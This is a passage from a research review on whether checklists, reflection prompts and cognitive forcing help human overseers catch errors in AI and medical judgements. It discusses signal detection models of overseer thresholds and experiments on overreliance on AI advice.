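The bare prompt had no reliable effect. A checklist that included the right diagnosis clearly raised accuracy, by 26 percentage points. When the checklist omitted the right diagnosis, accuracy was six points below the control group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment for case difficulty, the estimated loss was three points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an incomplete list harms accuracy, and serious harm remains possible.

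On the raw figures, the gains and losses from a hospital checklist would balance if it contained the right diagnosis in only about one case in five, because the gain when it does is much larger than the loss when it doesn't. Most real checklists probably include the right diagnosis more often than that. But the calculation depends heavily on the size of the loss, which is uncertain, and it treats every missed disease as equally serious. The diagnoses missing from a list may well be the rare ones that doctors are already inclined to miss.

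The checklists' effect on confidence is a stronger reason for caution. After the same adjustment, students with either kind of checklist were about 10 points more confident than the control group, but those with the incomplete list were no more accurate. They also ordered about as many tests as everyone else, of about the same relevance, so their extra confidence didn't come from a more thorough examination. An overseer who has ticked off every item on a list may feel similarly confident even if there is a fault that the list doesn't mention.

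Kämmer and colleagues found no reliable sign that the lists made students worse at knowing when they were right, but with only six cases per student, they could hardly have detected such an effect. The patients in those cases also had typical symptoms, and earlier research suggests that checklists and reflection help more when symptoms are unusual.

In this experiment, how much the list helped depended on how well it matched the case, so the same student could benefit from it with one patient and not with the next.

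### Checklists and experience

Some checklists direct attention to evidence instead of suggesting answers. Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer (2014), in *Finding and fixing mistakes*, gave one to 44 people (16 novices, 20 intermediates and 8 experts) who read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Each person interpreted ten traces and then checked each interpretation against six items, such as "Did I scan the entire strip to confirm the rhythm?"

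Novices corrected 2.6 of their mistakes on average, intermediates 1.6 and experts 0.5. According to the paper's summary, novices benefited disproportionately, but the difference was not significant (p = .20). With eight experts, the study was too small to settle whether novices benefit more. Experts also started with half as many mistakes, so they had fewer to correct. Novices corrected 8% of their initial mistakes and experts 3%, a smaller relative gap. No one rechecked the traces without the checklist, so some of the corrections may have come simply from a second look.

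Still, the trend is the opposite of the result in the 2010 experiment on reflection. This may be because this checklist shows a novice which features of the trace matter, whereas with deliberate reflection he has to work that out himself. The checklist replaces only some of the knowledge he lacks, because he still needs to recognise an abnormal interval when he sees one.

Sibbald and colleagues also asked people how they had read each trace, from instant recognition to analysing every component. Checklists didn't help most after instant recognition, as they should have if they worked by making people switch from intuition to analysis. This is evidence against the common view that a prompt helps mainly by slowing people down.

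### General warnings and specific knowledge

*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes several trials in which doctors or trainees were no more accurate when they had more time or were told to be slow and thorough. In one, residents told to slow down spent longer on their cases but made just as many mistakes. A tool for spotting one's own biases while reading electrocardiograms had no overall effect among emergency residents, internal medicine residents and heart specialists in training.

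The same review covers a trial by Sherbino and colleagues, who taught medical students "cognitive forcing strategies". In medicine, this phrase often means rules that doctors apply in their heads, such as always looking for a second fracture after finding the first. The trained students made no fewer errors on computer-based cases than students without the training. But Hartigan and colleagues also report that a mnemonic checklist improved students' decisions in written cases. They conclude that reflection may require adequate background knowledge to work.

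More senior people don't necessarily do better with a generic tool. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a tool that used the mnemonic SLOW. They gave cases designed to induce bias to medical professionals of varied seniority from Britain, Ireland and North America. The tool made no difference to accuracy, according to *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnosis.

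Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate generic method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, developed by Richards Heuer at the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations of an event across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The grid is much like the table doctors fill in for deliberate reflection.

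Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who worked however they liked with analysts who had just trained in the method and then used it. Those using the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability judgements were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found only mixed evidence that the method reduces confirmation bias, and analysts didn't follow all of its steps. The participants were working professionals, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the disappointing results, though they may have lacked the specific knowledge the task required.

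A Brazilian trial with 91 second-year residents at eight teaching hospitals offers the clearest evidence that specific knowledge matters (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020, *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*). Availability bias is the tendency to think something likely because it comes easily to mind, as the disease from the Wikipedia page did.

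Each resident first spent about two hours on practice cases. Half practised on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and half on diseases that cause jaundice. The residents used deliberate reflection on each case and listed the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. They then compared their answers with tables that experts had completed and marked the distinguishing findings they had missed.

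A week later, the researchers tried to bias the residents by showing each of them a case of either hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The residents then diagnosed new cases that resembled one of these diseases but had different causes. On the cases that resembled the disease they had been shown, residents who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, against 0.24 for those who had practised on the other group. On the remaining cases, the two sets of residents didn't differ significantly, and the interaction was significant (p = .02).

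This trial is useful because everyone had the same two hours of practice in reflecting. The planted disease still misled the residents who had practised on the wrong diseases, while residents who knew what to look for seemed to resist it. This suggests that reflection is not a general skill that protects people from bias.

The trial didn't include a group with only a generic prompt, so we can't tell how much better the training was than an instruction to consider alternatives. Even the trained residents got well under half of the hard cases right, and the protection extended only to the diseases they had studied. For the pension provider, the nearest equivalent would be to have reviewers sort drafts by whether they contain a particular mistake, such as the wrong pension age for someone's year of birth, and then show them which clues they had missed. That might make the box on the reviewer's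 screen more useful for drafts about pension ages, but it probably wouldn't help her with a draft about tax.

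## Why can the same instruction help one person and harm another?

In the medical experiments, whether people gained from reflection seemed to depend on their knowledge. But an instruction can help one overseer and harm another even if both have the same knowledge and respond the same way, because one may have trusted the AI too much to begin with and the other may not have.

### Two overseers and one shift

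Signal detection theory makes this precise. Suppose every AI output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as an odd figure or a claim that clashes with what she remembers. Right outputs sometimes look a little off and wrong ones can look fine, so the evidence from each kind follows a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The mean is 0 for right outputs and 1.5 for wrong ones, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a quarter of the outputs are wrong. The overseer flags an output when the evidence exceeds her threshold, called her criterion. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two means, 1.5.

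Two overseers have this sensitivity. The deferential one flags an output only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, and the suspicious one when it exceeds 1.3. A prompt lowers both thresholds by 0.7.

| Overseer | Threshold | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential, before | 2.5 | 15.9% | 0.6% | 78.5% |
| Deferential, after | 1.8 | 38.2% | 3.6% | 81.9% |
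| Suspicious, before | 1.3 | 57.9% | 9.7% | 82.2% |
| Suspicious, after | 0.6 | 81.6% | 27.4% | 74.8% |

Both overseers catch more errors after the prompt, but only the deferential one becomes more accurate. Over 1,000 outputs, she catches 56 more errors and raises 22 more false alarms, while the suspicious overseer catches 59 more errors and raises 133 more false alarms. Most correct outputs produce evidence close to 0, so lowering a threshold flags more of them when it is already near 0. An overseer who approved everything unread would be right 75% of the time, slightly more often than the suspicious overseer after her prompt.

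The most accurate threshold in this model is about 1.48, which gives 82.5% accuracy. The suspicious overseer started close to it. Lowering the threshold by 0.7 raises accuracy for anyone who starts above about 1.86 and lowers it for anyone who starts below that. The deferential overseer is now at 1.8, so a second prompt of the same strength would take her to 1.1 and lower her accuracy slightly, to 81.2%. The prompts don't change either overseer's sensitivity.

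The arithmetic is certain, but a drop of 0.7 is an assumption, and real instructions may have a much smaller effect. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes. At the start of the advised session, the researchers told one group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. They told the other group that the AI was very good but could still make errors.

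The cautioned group rejected 55.8% of the wrong advice and 14.9% of the correct advice, compared with 54.0% and 14.1% in the other group. If rejecting advice counts as flagging it, the threshold differed by only about 0.04 on the model's scale, and sensitivity was about 1.2 in both groups. The statistical tests favoured no difference in how often people accepted advice. In a separate analysis of how well people classified the images, the cautioned group benefited slightly less from correct advice and was not clearly less harmed by wrong advice.

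A single caution at the start of a session is a weak prompt, though. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce overreliance, and a box that an overseer must fill in for every draft might shift her threshold more. Peters and Scharlau's own experiment also suggests that people start with different thresholds. Participants who reported more trust in the AI gained more from its correct advice and lost more from its wrong advice (correlations of .38 and −.39).

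### When false alarms are cheap

A missed error and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount, but at work they are rarely equally bad. A missed error in a pension age could lead a customer to retire too early, while sending back a correct draft may take up five minutes of a colleague's time.

Suppose a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss per output is then 0.25 × the share of errors missed × 10, plus 0.75 × the share of correct outputs flagged. The prompt lowers the suspicious overseer's expected loss from about 1.12 to 0.67, even though her accuracy drops by more than seven points. It lowers the deferential overseer's expected loss from 2.11 to 1.57.

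So the prompt that seemed to harm the suspicious overseer reduced the damage from her mistakes by about 40%. The prompt reduces that damage when a missed error is more than about 2.25 times as damaging as a false alarm, and increases it when the ratio is lower.

Signal detection theory also gives the cheapest threshold for any pair of costs. With sensitivity *d*, it is

*d*/2 + ln(*β*)/*d*

where *β* is the number of right outputs per wrong one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. With equal costs, *β* is 3 and the threshold is 1.48. With misses ten times as costly, *β* is 0.3 and the threshold falls to about −0.05. By that standard, the suspicious overseer still isn't suspicious enough after her prompt.

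We can't judge whether a prompt harms someone without specifying how bad each mistake is. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance on AI lacks a formal statistical basis, and proposes a new definition based on decision theory.

The ten-to-one figure also needs some care, because each false alarm can do more harm when there are many of them. With a threshold of 0.6, the suspicious overseer flags 41% of all outputs, and half of those are fine. The colleagues who recheck them may start approving flagged outputs without checking them properly, so the errors she caught would get out anyway.

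### Correcting for a bias that isn't there

The model so far moves everyone's threshold by the same amount, but psychologists have good reason to doubt that people respond so uniformly. In Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model, people correct for the bias they *believe* they have. According to *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), to correct for a bias a person must look for possible biases and find one, have a theory of which way it pushes her judgement and how strongly, and be willing and able to adjust for it.

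An overseer's theory of her own bias can be wrong. If she overestimates the bias, she overcorrects. If she has no bias, her correction creates one in the direction opposite to the one she assumed. If she is wrong about the bias's direction, her correction makes it worse.

Petty and colleagues tested this with 56 students at Ohio State University. The students first read an interview in which a speaker either praised Ohio State students or called them inferior to those at the rival University of Michigan. They then read the speaker's speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. Some students had little reason or opportunity to think about the speech, because the exams were ten years away and they had to remember a seven-digit number. For the others, the exams could start the following year and they had only one digit to remember. Just before the students gave their opinion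 of the exams, the researchers asked some of them not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

Without that request, the distracted students favoured the exams much more when they liked the speaker (an average score of 12.1 against 6.0). The attentive students' scores barely differed (9.0 against 8.4), presumably because they had judged the arguments. The request changed both groups' opinions in much the same way. This removed the distracted students' bias, but the attentive students had almost none to remove, so they ended up more persuaded by the speaker who had insulted them than by the one who had praised them.

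Similarly, a notice that people tend to trust AI too much could help the pension reviewer if she trusts it too much. But if she has been checking every draft against the rules, the notice may lead her to mark drafts down to correct for trust she never placed in them.

However, only about 14 attentive students judged the exams without the request, so the evidence that they started out unbiased is weak. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 120 students, also found that a similar request removed the speaker's influence, but it didn't separate attentive from distracted readers.

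The theory explains why warnings have inconsistent effects. A 1994 research review quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010) reported that making people aware of a possible bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes did nothing. Wegener, Kerr and colleagues (2000), in *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments*, applied the theory to judges' instructions to juries.

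It also predicts that the same instruction can move two reviewers' thresholds in opposite directions, which a uniform shift can't do. If both are told to "correct for any bias you may have", the one who thinks she is too trusting should reject more drafts, and the one who thinks she is too hard on the AI should approve more.

### Looking again without knowing what to look for

A prompt can also change the evidence. Someone who re-examines an answer without the relevant knowledge may find objections unrelated to whether it is wrong. In the model, such objections add noise to the evidence. Suppose a second look leaves the suspicious overseer's threshold at 1.3 but adds random noise as large as the original spread of the evidence. Her accuracy falls from 82.2% to 75.5%, almost as low as after the shift in threshold. But she catches 55.6% of the errors, slightly fewer than before, and flags 17.9%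 of the right outputs, nearly twice as many.

A manager who saw only the overseer's accuracy could not tell these two cases apart. In the first, the overseer has become too strict for the job, and a reminder about false alarms might fix the problem. In the second, she has become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and she needs either more knowledge or no prompt.

If this explanation is right, the instruction should harm people who know little about the case, whatever their threshold, and harm them less once they get the missing knowledge. The medical students who changed right diagnoses to wrong ones at least as often as the reverse fit this explanation. Peters and Scharlau also suggest that distrusting an AI may help only experts in the subject.

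### Effort only from the willing

Some people simply don't do what the prompt asks. One reviewer fills in her box with care and another types "might be out of date" a hundred times a day. On this account, the prompt should help people who like effortful thinking and merely waste everyone else's time. (The struggle to find reasons, discussed earlier in connection with "consider the opposite", could harm people who do try.)

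Willingness can also change with circumstances. Partway through Petty and colleagues' experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, and the researchers separately analysed the students who took part after the game. Before the game, students asked to set aside their feelings about the speaker reported trying harder to do so than the rest (8.2 against 6.9 on an 11-point scale). After it, the figures were 5.1 and 4.8, and the request had no effect on students' opinions. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for a dislike they feel is justified. A reviewer who was recently blamed for an AI's mistake might well ignore a request to judge its next draft fairly.

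### Using reflection to defend a view

The most worrying possibility is that people think harder to reach the answer they want. If so, a prompt to reflect would make a biased overseer more biased, especially if she reasons well.

The best-known evidence comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013), in which 1,111 American adults saw a small table of results from an invented study. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. People who used the cream were more likely to get worse, since 75% of them improved, against 84% of non-users. But the cream looks good at a glance, because far more of its users got better than got worse.

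Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down. The researchers also switched the column labels for some participants, so the correct answer varied. Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

People with high numeracy (skill with numbers and a habit of reasoning carefully about them) did much better than less numerate people on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose side the data favoured were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

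Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively. They accepted the quick, wrong reading of the table when it suited them and worked out the correct answer only when it didn't.

Later studies have mostly failed to find this. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five divisive topics. People were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when it didn't. On gun control, the original topic, numeracy helped more when the answer didn't suit them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

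In emails published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan argued that one team shouldn't claim a failed replication when its sample and design differed from his. That objection is weaker against Stagnaro and colleagues, whose sample was nationally representative and twice the size of the original. One of the original researchers had also agreed that the panel they drew it from was representative enough.

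One count of attempts to replicate the motivated numeracy effect lists one independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) is among the failures, although it did find motivated reasoning in general. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable count of four earlier successes, one of them by members of the original team. Its own study had 746 participants, rather than the planned 1,600. The paper reports reproducing the effect, but it found no evidence that numerate people were more polarised, which is the part of the effect that matters here.

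Even if the original finding had held up, it would not show how a prompt affects people, because numeracy is a trait, not an instruction. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, came closer to testing a prompt by changing how long people had to think. About 1,200 Swedes interpreted tables about refugees and crime, and about gender quotas and company profits. Half had 45 seconds for each table and the rest had as long as they liked. People without a time limit were about 18 points more accurate on refugees and 7 or 8 points more accurate on quotas. If people think mainly to defend their views, the extra time should have widened the gap between the two political sides, but there was no detectable widening on either topic.

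Numeracy appeared to shrink the political gap on refugees and widen it on quotas, but neither interaction was statistically significant in the study's main regressions.

Overseers probably go easier on outputs that suit their politics, but there is little reason to think that asking them to reflect makes this worse. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. A provider's pension age isn't one of them, though a rater who scores a model's answers about gun control is more at risk here.

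### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can be true. A prompt could lower a reviewer's threshold and also lead her to look for faults she can't recognise. But the explanations predict different results in an experiment that includes both right and wrong outputs and tests each overseer with and without the prompt.

| Explanation | Who does worse | What else should happen |
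|---|---|---|
| Same shift, different starting points | People whose threshold was already low | Catches and false alarms both rise; sensitivity stays the same |
| Correcting for a believed bias | People who are wrong about their own bias | Thresholds move in different directions, depending on what people believe |
| Too little knowledge | People who don't know the subject | Sensitivity falls; supplying the knowledge removes the harm |
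| Effort only from the willing | Nobody, apart from lost time | Gains appear only among people who spend time and write real reasons |
| Defending a view | People for whom the right answer is unwelcome | The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers widens |

Changing the share of wrong outputs is a particularly useful test because it distinguishes a lower threshold from a loss of sensitivity. If half of the outputs were wrong instead of a quarter, lowering the threshold from 1.3 to 0.6 would raise the suspicious overseer's accuracy from 74.1% to 77.1%, while added noise would still lower it, to 68.9%. If only 5% were wrong, the prompt would reduce even the deferential overseer's accuracy, from 95.2% to 93.5%. The pension provider's trial used 50 wrong drafts in 100, so the provider could approve a prompt that makes the same reviewers less accurate in ordinary work, where most drafts are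 right.

Researchers could test whether people correct for a bias they only believe they have. They would tell some overseers that reviewers usually trust the AI too much and others that reviewers usually trust it too little, then give everyone the same request to correct for bias. If the two groups' thresholds for accepting the AI's output move apart, their beliefs about the bias explain the difference. Asking people beforehand which way they lean is easier but less convincing, because someone who says she is too trusting may be right, and so may be correcting a real bias.

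## Which users of AI advice gain from being made to think first?

One of these explanations is that prompts help only people who are willing to make an effort. Researchers have tested it on people who receive advice from an AI. Most of the tests use cognitive forcing, and several also measure need for cognition to gauge that willingness.

### The meal experiment

Much of this research builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 American online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from a second list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time.

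A simulated AI gave advice, which the researchers made wrong for a quarter of the meals. In those cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of rice, chicken and carrots and suggest replacing the carrots. Anyone who looked carefully at the photograph had a fair chance of noticing the error, so the task suits an intervention that makes people look again.

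In the two plain designs, people saw the AI's suggestions at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. One of them also showed a note when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same advice and explanation, but one showed them only on request, one only after people had given their own answer, and one only after a 30-second wait. In a sixth design, people worked without AI. Each participant tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

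| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with plain explanations. Even with forcing, they did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, and the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another.

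If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it probably lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that on those meals people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. A five-point loss on three-quarters of the meals offsets most of a 19-point gain on the remaining quarter. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and may be due to chance, so the one-in-five threshold is only a guide. But many AI systems used at work are wrong less often than that, and for them forcing would be justified only if the errors people would otherwise miss were serious enough to outweigh the lost accuracy.

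### Who gained

Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mostly help people who were already doing well, so they asked participants four questions about need for cognition and split the participants into halves by score. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for plain explanations and the second is for forcing.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
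| Both choices right, when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 44% → 43% | 25% → 21% |

The researchers concluded that forcing people to think first helped the high group more. The high group's gain in fully correct answers was statistically significant and the low group's wasn't, but that alone doesn't show that the two gains differ. On the easier measure, both groups gained significantly and by similar amounts.

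The groups may have differed on the harder measure because of what people had to do after spotting the mistake. The AI suggested replacements for the wrong ingredient, so anyone who noticed the rice had to find a substitute for it without help, comparing about ten options on both carbohydrates and flavour. Forcing seems to have made both groups look again at the photograph, but perhaps only people who like this sort of puzzle went on to work through the options.

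With plain explanations, the high group chose the AI's wrong ingredient much more often than the low group did (third row), even though the high group is usually seen as the more critical one. The low group more often made a different mistake of their own (38% of the time, against 16%), which the paper doesn't count as overreliance. Forcing cut overreliance by about a quarter in both groups, so the high group's larger drop in percentage points may reflect a higher starting point rather than a stronger response.

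The experiment did not show harm to either group. The low group's accuracy over all meals fell by four points, but the difference wasn't significant, so the result is consistent with either no harm or modest harm.

The high group, which had more clearly benefited from the forcing designs, trusted and liked them less than the plain ones, while the low group's ratings hardly differed. Across the whole sample, people who trusted and liked a design more did worse with it when the AI was wrong. An employer who lets staff choose the interface they prefer could easily end up with the one with which they catch the fewest errors. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a view that professionals in medicine or law might put up with more effort, while ordinary users typically abandon systems that demand it.

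### Does need for cognition matter elsewhere?

In 2025, Sander de Jong and colleagues tested another kind of forcing, partial explanations, in two experiments with 264 and 210 participants. These explanations leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to fill it in. According to de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, need for cognition again made a difference, as did the difficulty of the task. People engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI.

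That second result is a problem for oversight because it suggests that making people think first has the least effect on the cases where an overseer most needs help. The pension reviewer might think hard about drafts on rules she knows but still approve drafts on unfamiliar rules without checking them. Even a keen reviewer would do this if she had no way to begin checking.

Leaving something out can also make an answer harder to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people from manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. It cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If a draft quotes the pension rule it relies on, the reviewer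 can compare the two in seconds. Hiding half the rule would make the draft harder to check without making her more likely to find a mistake.

The same paper describes a test in a more serious setting, where 373 participants used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. This fits the idea that forcing does little for people who dislike the effort, but it doesn't mean that forcing made their judgements worse.

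Not every study finds that need for cognition matters. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications, most with AI advice and one of several kinds of explanation. People high and low in need for cognition didn't differ significantly in accuracy or in how demanding they found the task. But the study used no cognitive forcing, so participants were free to ignore the explanations.

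Cau and Spano suggest, based on earlier work, that need for cognition may matter mainly when people have to do something to get or use the help. In one experiment on music recommendations, where people had to click to see an explanation, explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident about their playlists and people high in it less confident. A follow-up that always displayed the explanations found no such difference. In a nutrition study that Cau and Spano count as an exception, people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations shown without a recommendation. That study may fit the pattern, because people who get only an explanation have to work out the recommendation themselves.

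Cau and Spano also propose that differences between people shrink as tasks become more complex. In a study of hard mazes that they review, need for cognition had no detectable effect on overreliance, possibly because nearly everyone gave up and followed the AI. If both ideas are right, the trait should matter most on tasks that are hard enough to require effort but easy enough for effort to succeed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a paper on adapting help to the user, still treats need for cognition as a particularly relevant difference between people.

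### The question matters too

The wording of a forcing question may matter more than the personality of the person answering it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The AI produced a plan of the steps it would take and a draft. Three groups had to answer questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One group had to identify what the AI had assumed, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third had to do both. A control group went straight to the draft.

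The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the task feel more demanding. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even worse. But participants found the "what if" question more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on which one people like.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a wrong assumption is a fault in the AI's work. If the AI has assumed that every review is about the same product, the user can check whether that is true. Imagining a different plan doesn't necessarily reveal anything wrong with the AI's plan.

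People's thinking habits and their familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their judgement of the AI's work, but overreliance depended mainly on which question they got. Revising more often is not the same as relying less on the AI, because people who often change their minds will abandon some right judgements along with the wrong ones. A study that counts only revisions could therefore conclude that thoughtful people benefit most from a prompt when they just change their minds more often.

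### Knowing how good one's own answer is

Someone who answers first and then sees the AI disagree has to decide which of them is more likely to be right. If she overrates her own judgement, she will reject good advice, and if she underrates it, she will accept bad advice. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompting people to "consider the opposite" helps them judge how far to trust themselves.

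In one experiment, 241 people predicted others' income from a profile of personal characteristics and stated their confidence in each prediction. One group first had to say which features of the profile might favour a different prediction, and what the most likely reason would be if they were wrong. A second group bet coins on their predictions. A third had already practised with feedback on their accuracy and confidence, and a control group did none of these things.

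The researchers measured calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. If a person is 90% sure of each of ten answers but gets seven right, her confidence is 20 percentage points too high. They grouped predictions by stated confidence, calculated this gap for each group, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more predictions.

All three methods made people more accurate than the control group, but only feedback and considering the opposite improved calibration. People who considered the opposite found the task more complex and mentally demanding than the other groups did. The control group's confidence was the least accurate, yet they thought it was more appropriate than people who had feedback or considered the opposite thought theirs was. An overseer's sense that she doesn't need a prompt is therefore probably poor evidence that she doesn't.

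These are average effects from an experiment without an AI, so they don't show who would handle AI advice better after considering the opposite. Ma and colleagues ran a further experiment with an AI, but they tested feedback instead because people found it less taxing. Feedback improved accuracy and reduced underreliance, but it didn't reduce overreliance. So knowing their own ability better can make people *more* willing to take good advice, which an instruction to be suspicious of the AI would be unlikely to do.

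### When effort isn't worth it

Need for cognition is one reason people differ in how much effort they make. Another is whether the effort pays. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even a perfectly rational person with accurate information can rely too much on an AI. In their model, she accepts the advice when

*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

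where *P*<sub>AI</sub> is the AI's chance of being right, *P*<sub>H</sub> is her own chance if she works out the answer, *λ* is the cost of her effort, *γ* is the reward for a right answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward and penalty add up to six pence and the effort is worth one penny to her. She should then accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than her own.

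In the model, a person who enjoys thinking has a smaller *λ*, which is one possible reason why need for cognition might matter. Employers might get the same result by paying a bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI. In the model, a bonus of *λ*/*P*<sub>H</sub> cancels the distortion because the amount the person can expect to earn from it just offsets her effort.

Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, people saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group got a fixed payment for every right answer. A second got a smaller payment plus a flat bonus for every image they classified correctly themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

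| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice, where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy on those images | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accepted the advice, where people were better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accuracy on those images | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's advice less often, even on images where it was better than they were. The flat bonus cut acceptance on those images by more than half. An overseer who responded to a forcing prompt this way would spend a lot of time redoing work that was already right.

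But accuracy on the same images didn't fall, because many people who chose to solve an image then gave the AI's answer anyway. Some had presumably reached it independently, while others admitted in their comments that they were after the bonus. The downside was mostly extra effort, at least with the targeted bonus, which people found more taxing than working without a bonus. They completed an average of 23.6 images with the targeted bonus and 25.4 without a bonus.

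The paper reports the small changes in accuracy as statistically significant, but they amount to at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people couldn't establish differences that small. The fall in acceptance is much larger and better supported. The experiment changed people's pay rather than telling them to think, so it can't show how much good advice a prompt would lead people to reject.

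### Groups that start in different places

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which the study defined as praising effort and not ability. An AI judged 80% of the responses correctly. Except in the third row, the figures below are for judgements made with only the AI's verdict on screen.

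| | Tutors | Lay participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (underreliance) | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice (overreliance) | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70.3% | 74.2% |

The two groups were about equally accurate without AI, but tutors rejected more of its advice than lay participants did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both differences were significant. Their training may have made tutors more confident in their own judgement without improving it, at least on this task. But the tutors were also much younger than the lay participants, 22 on average against 39, so training may not be the reason.

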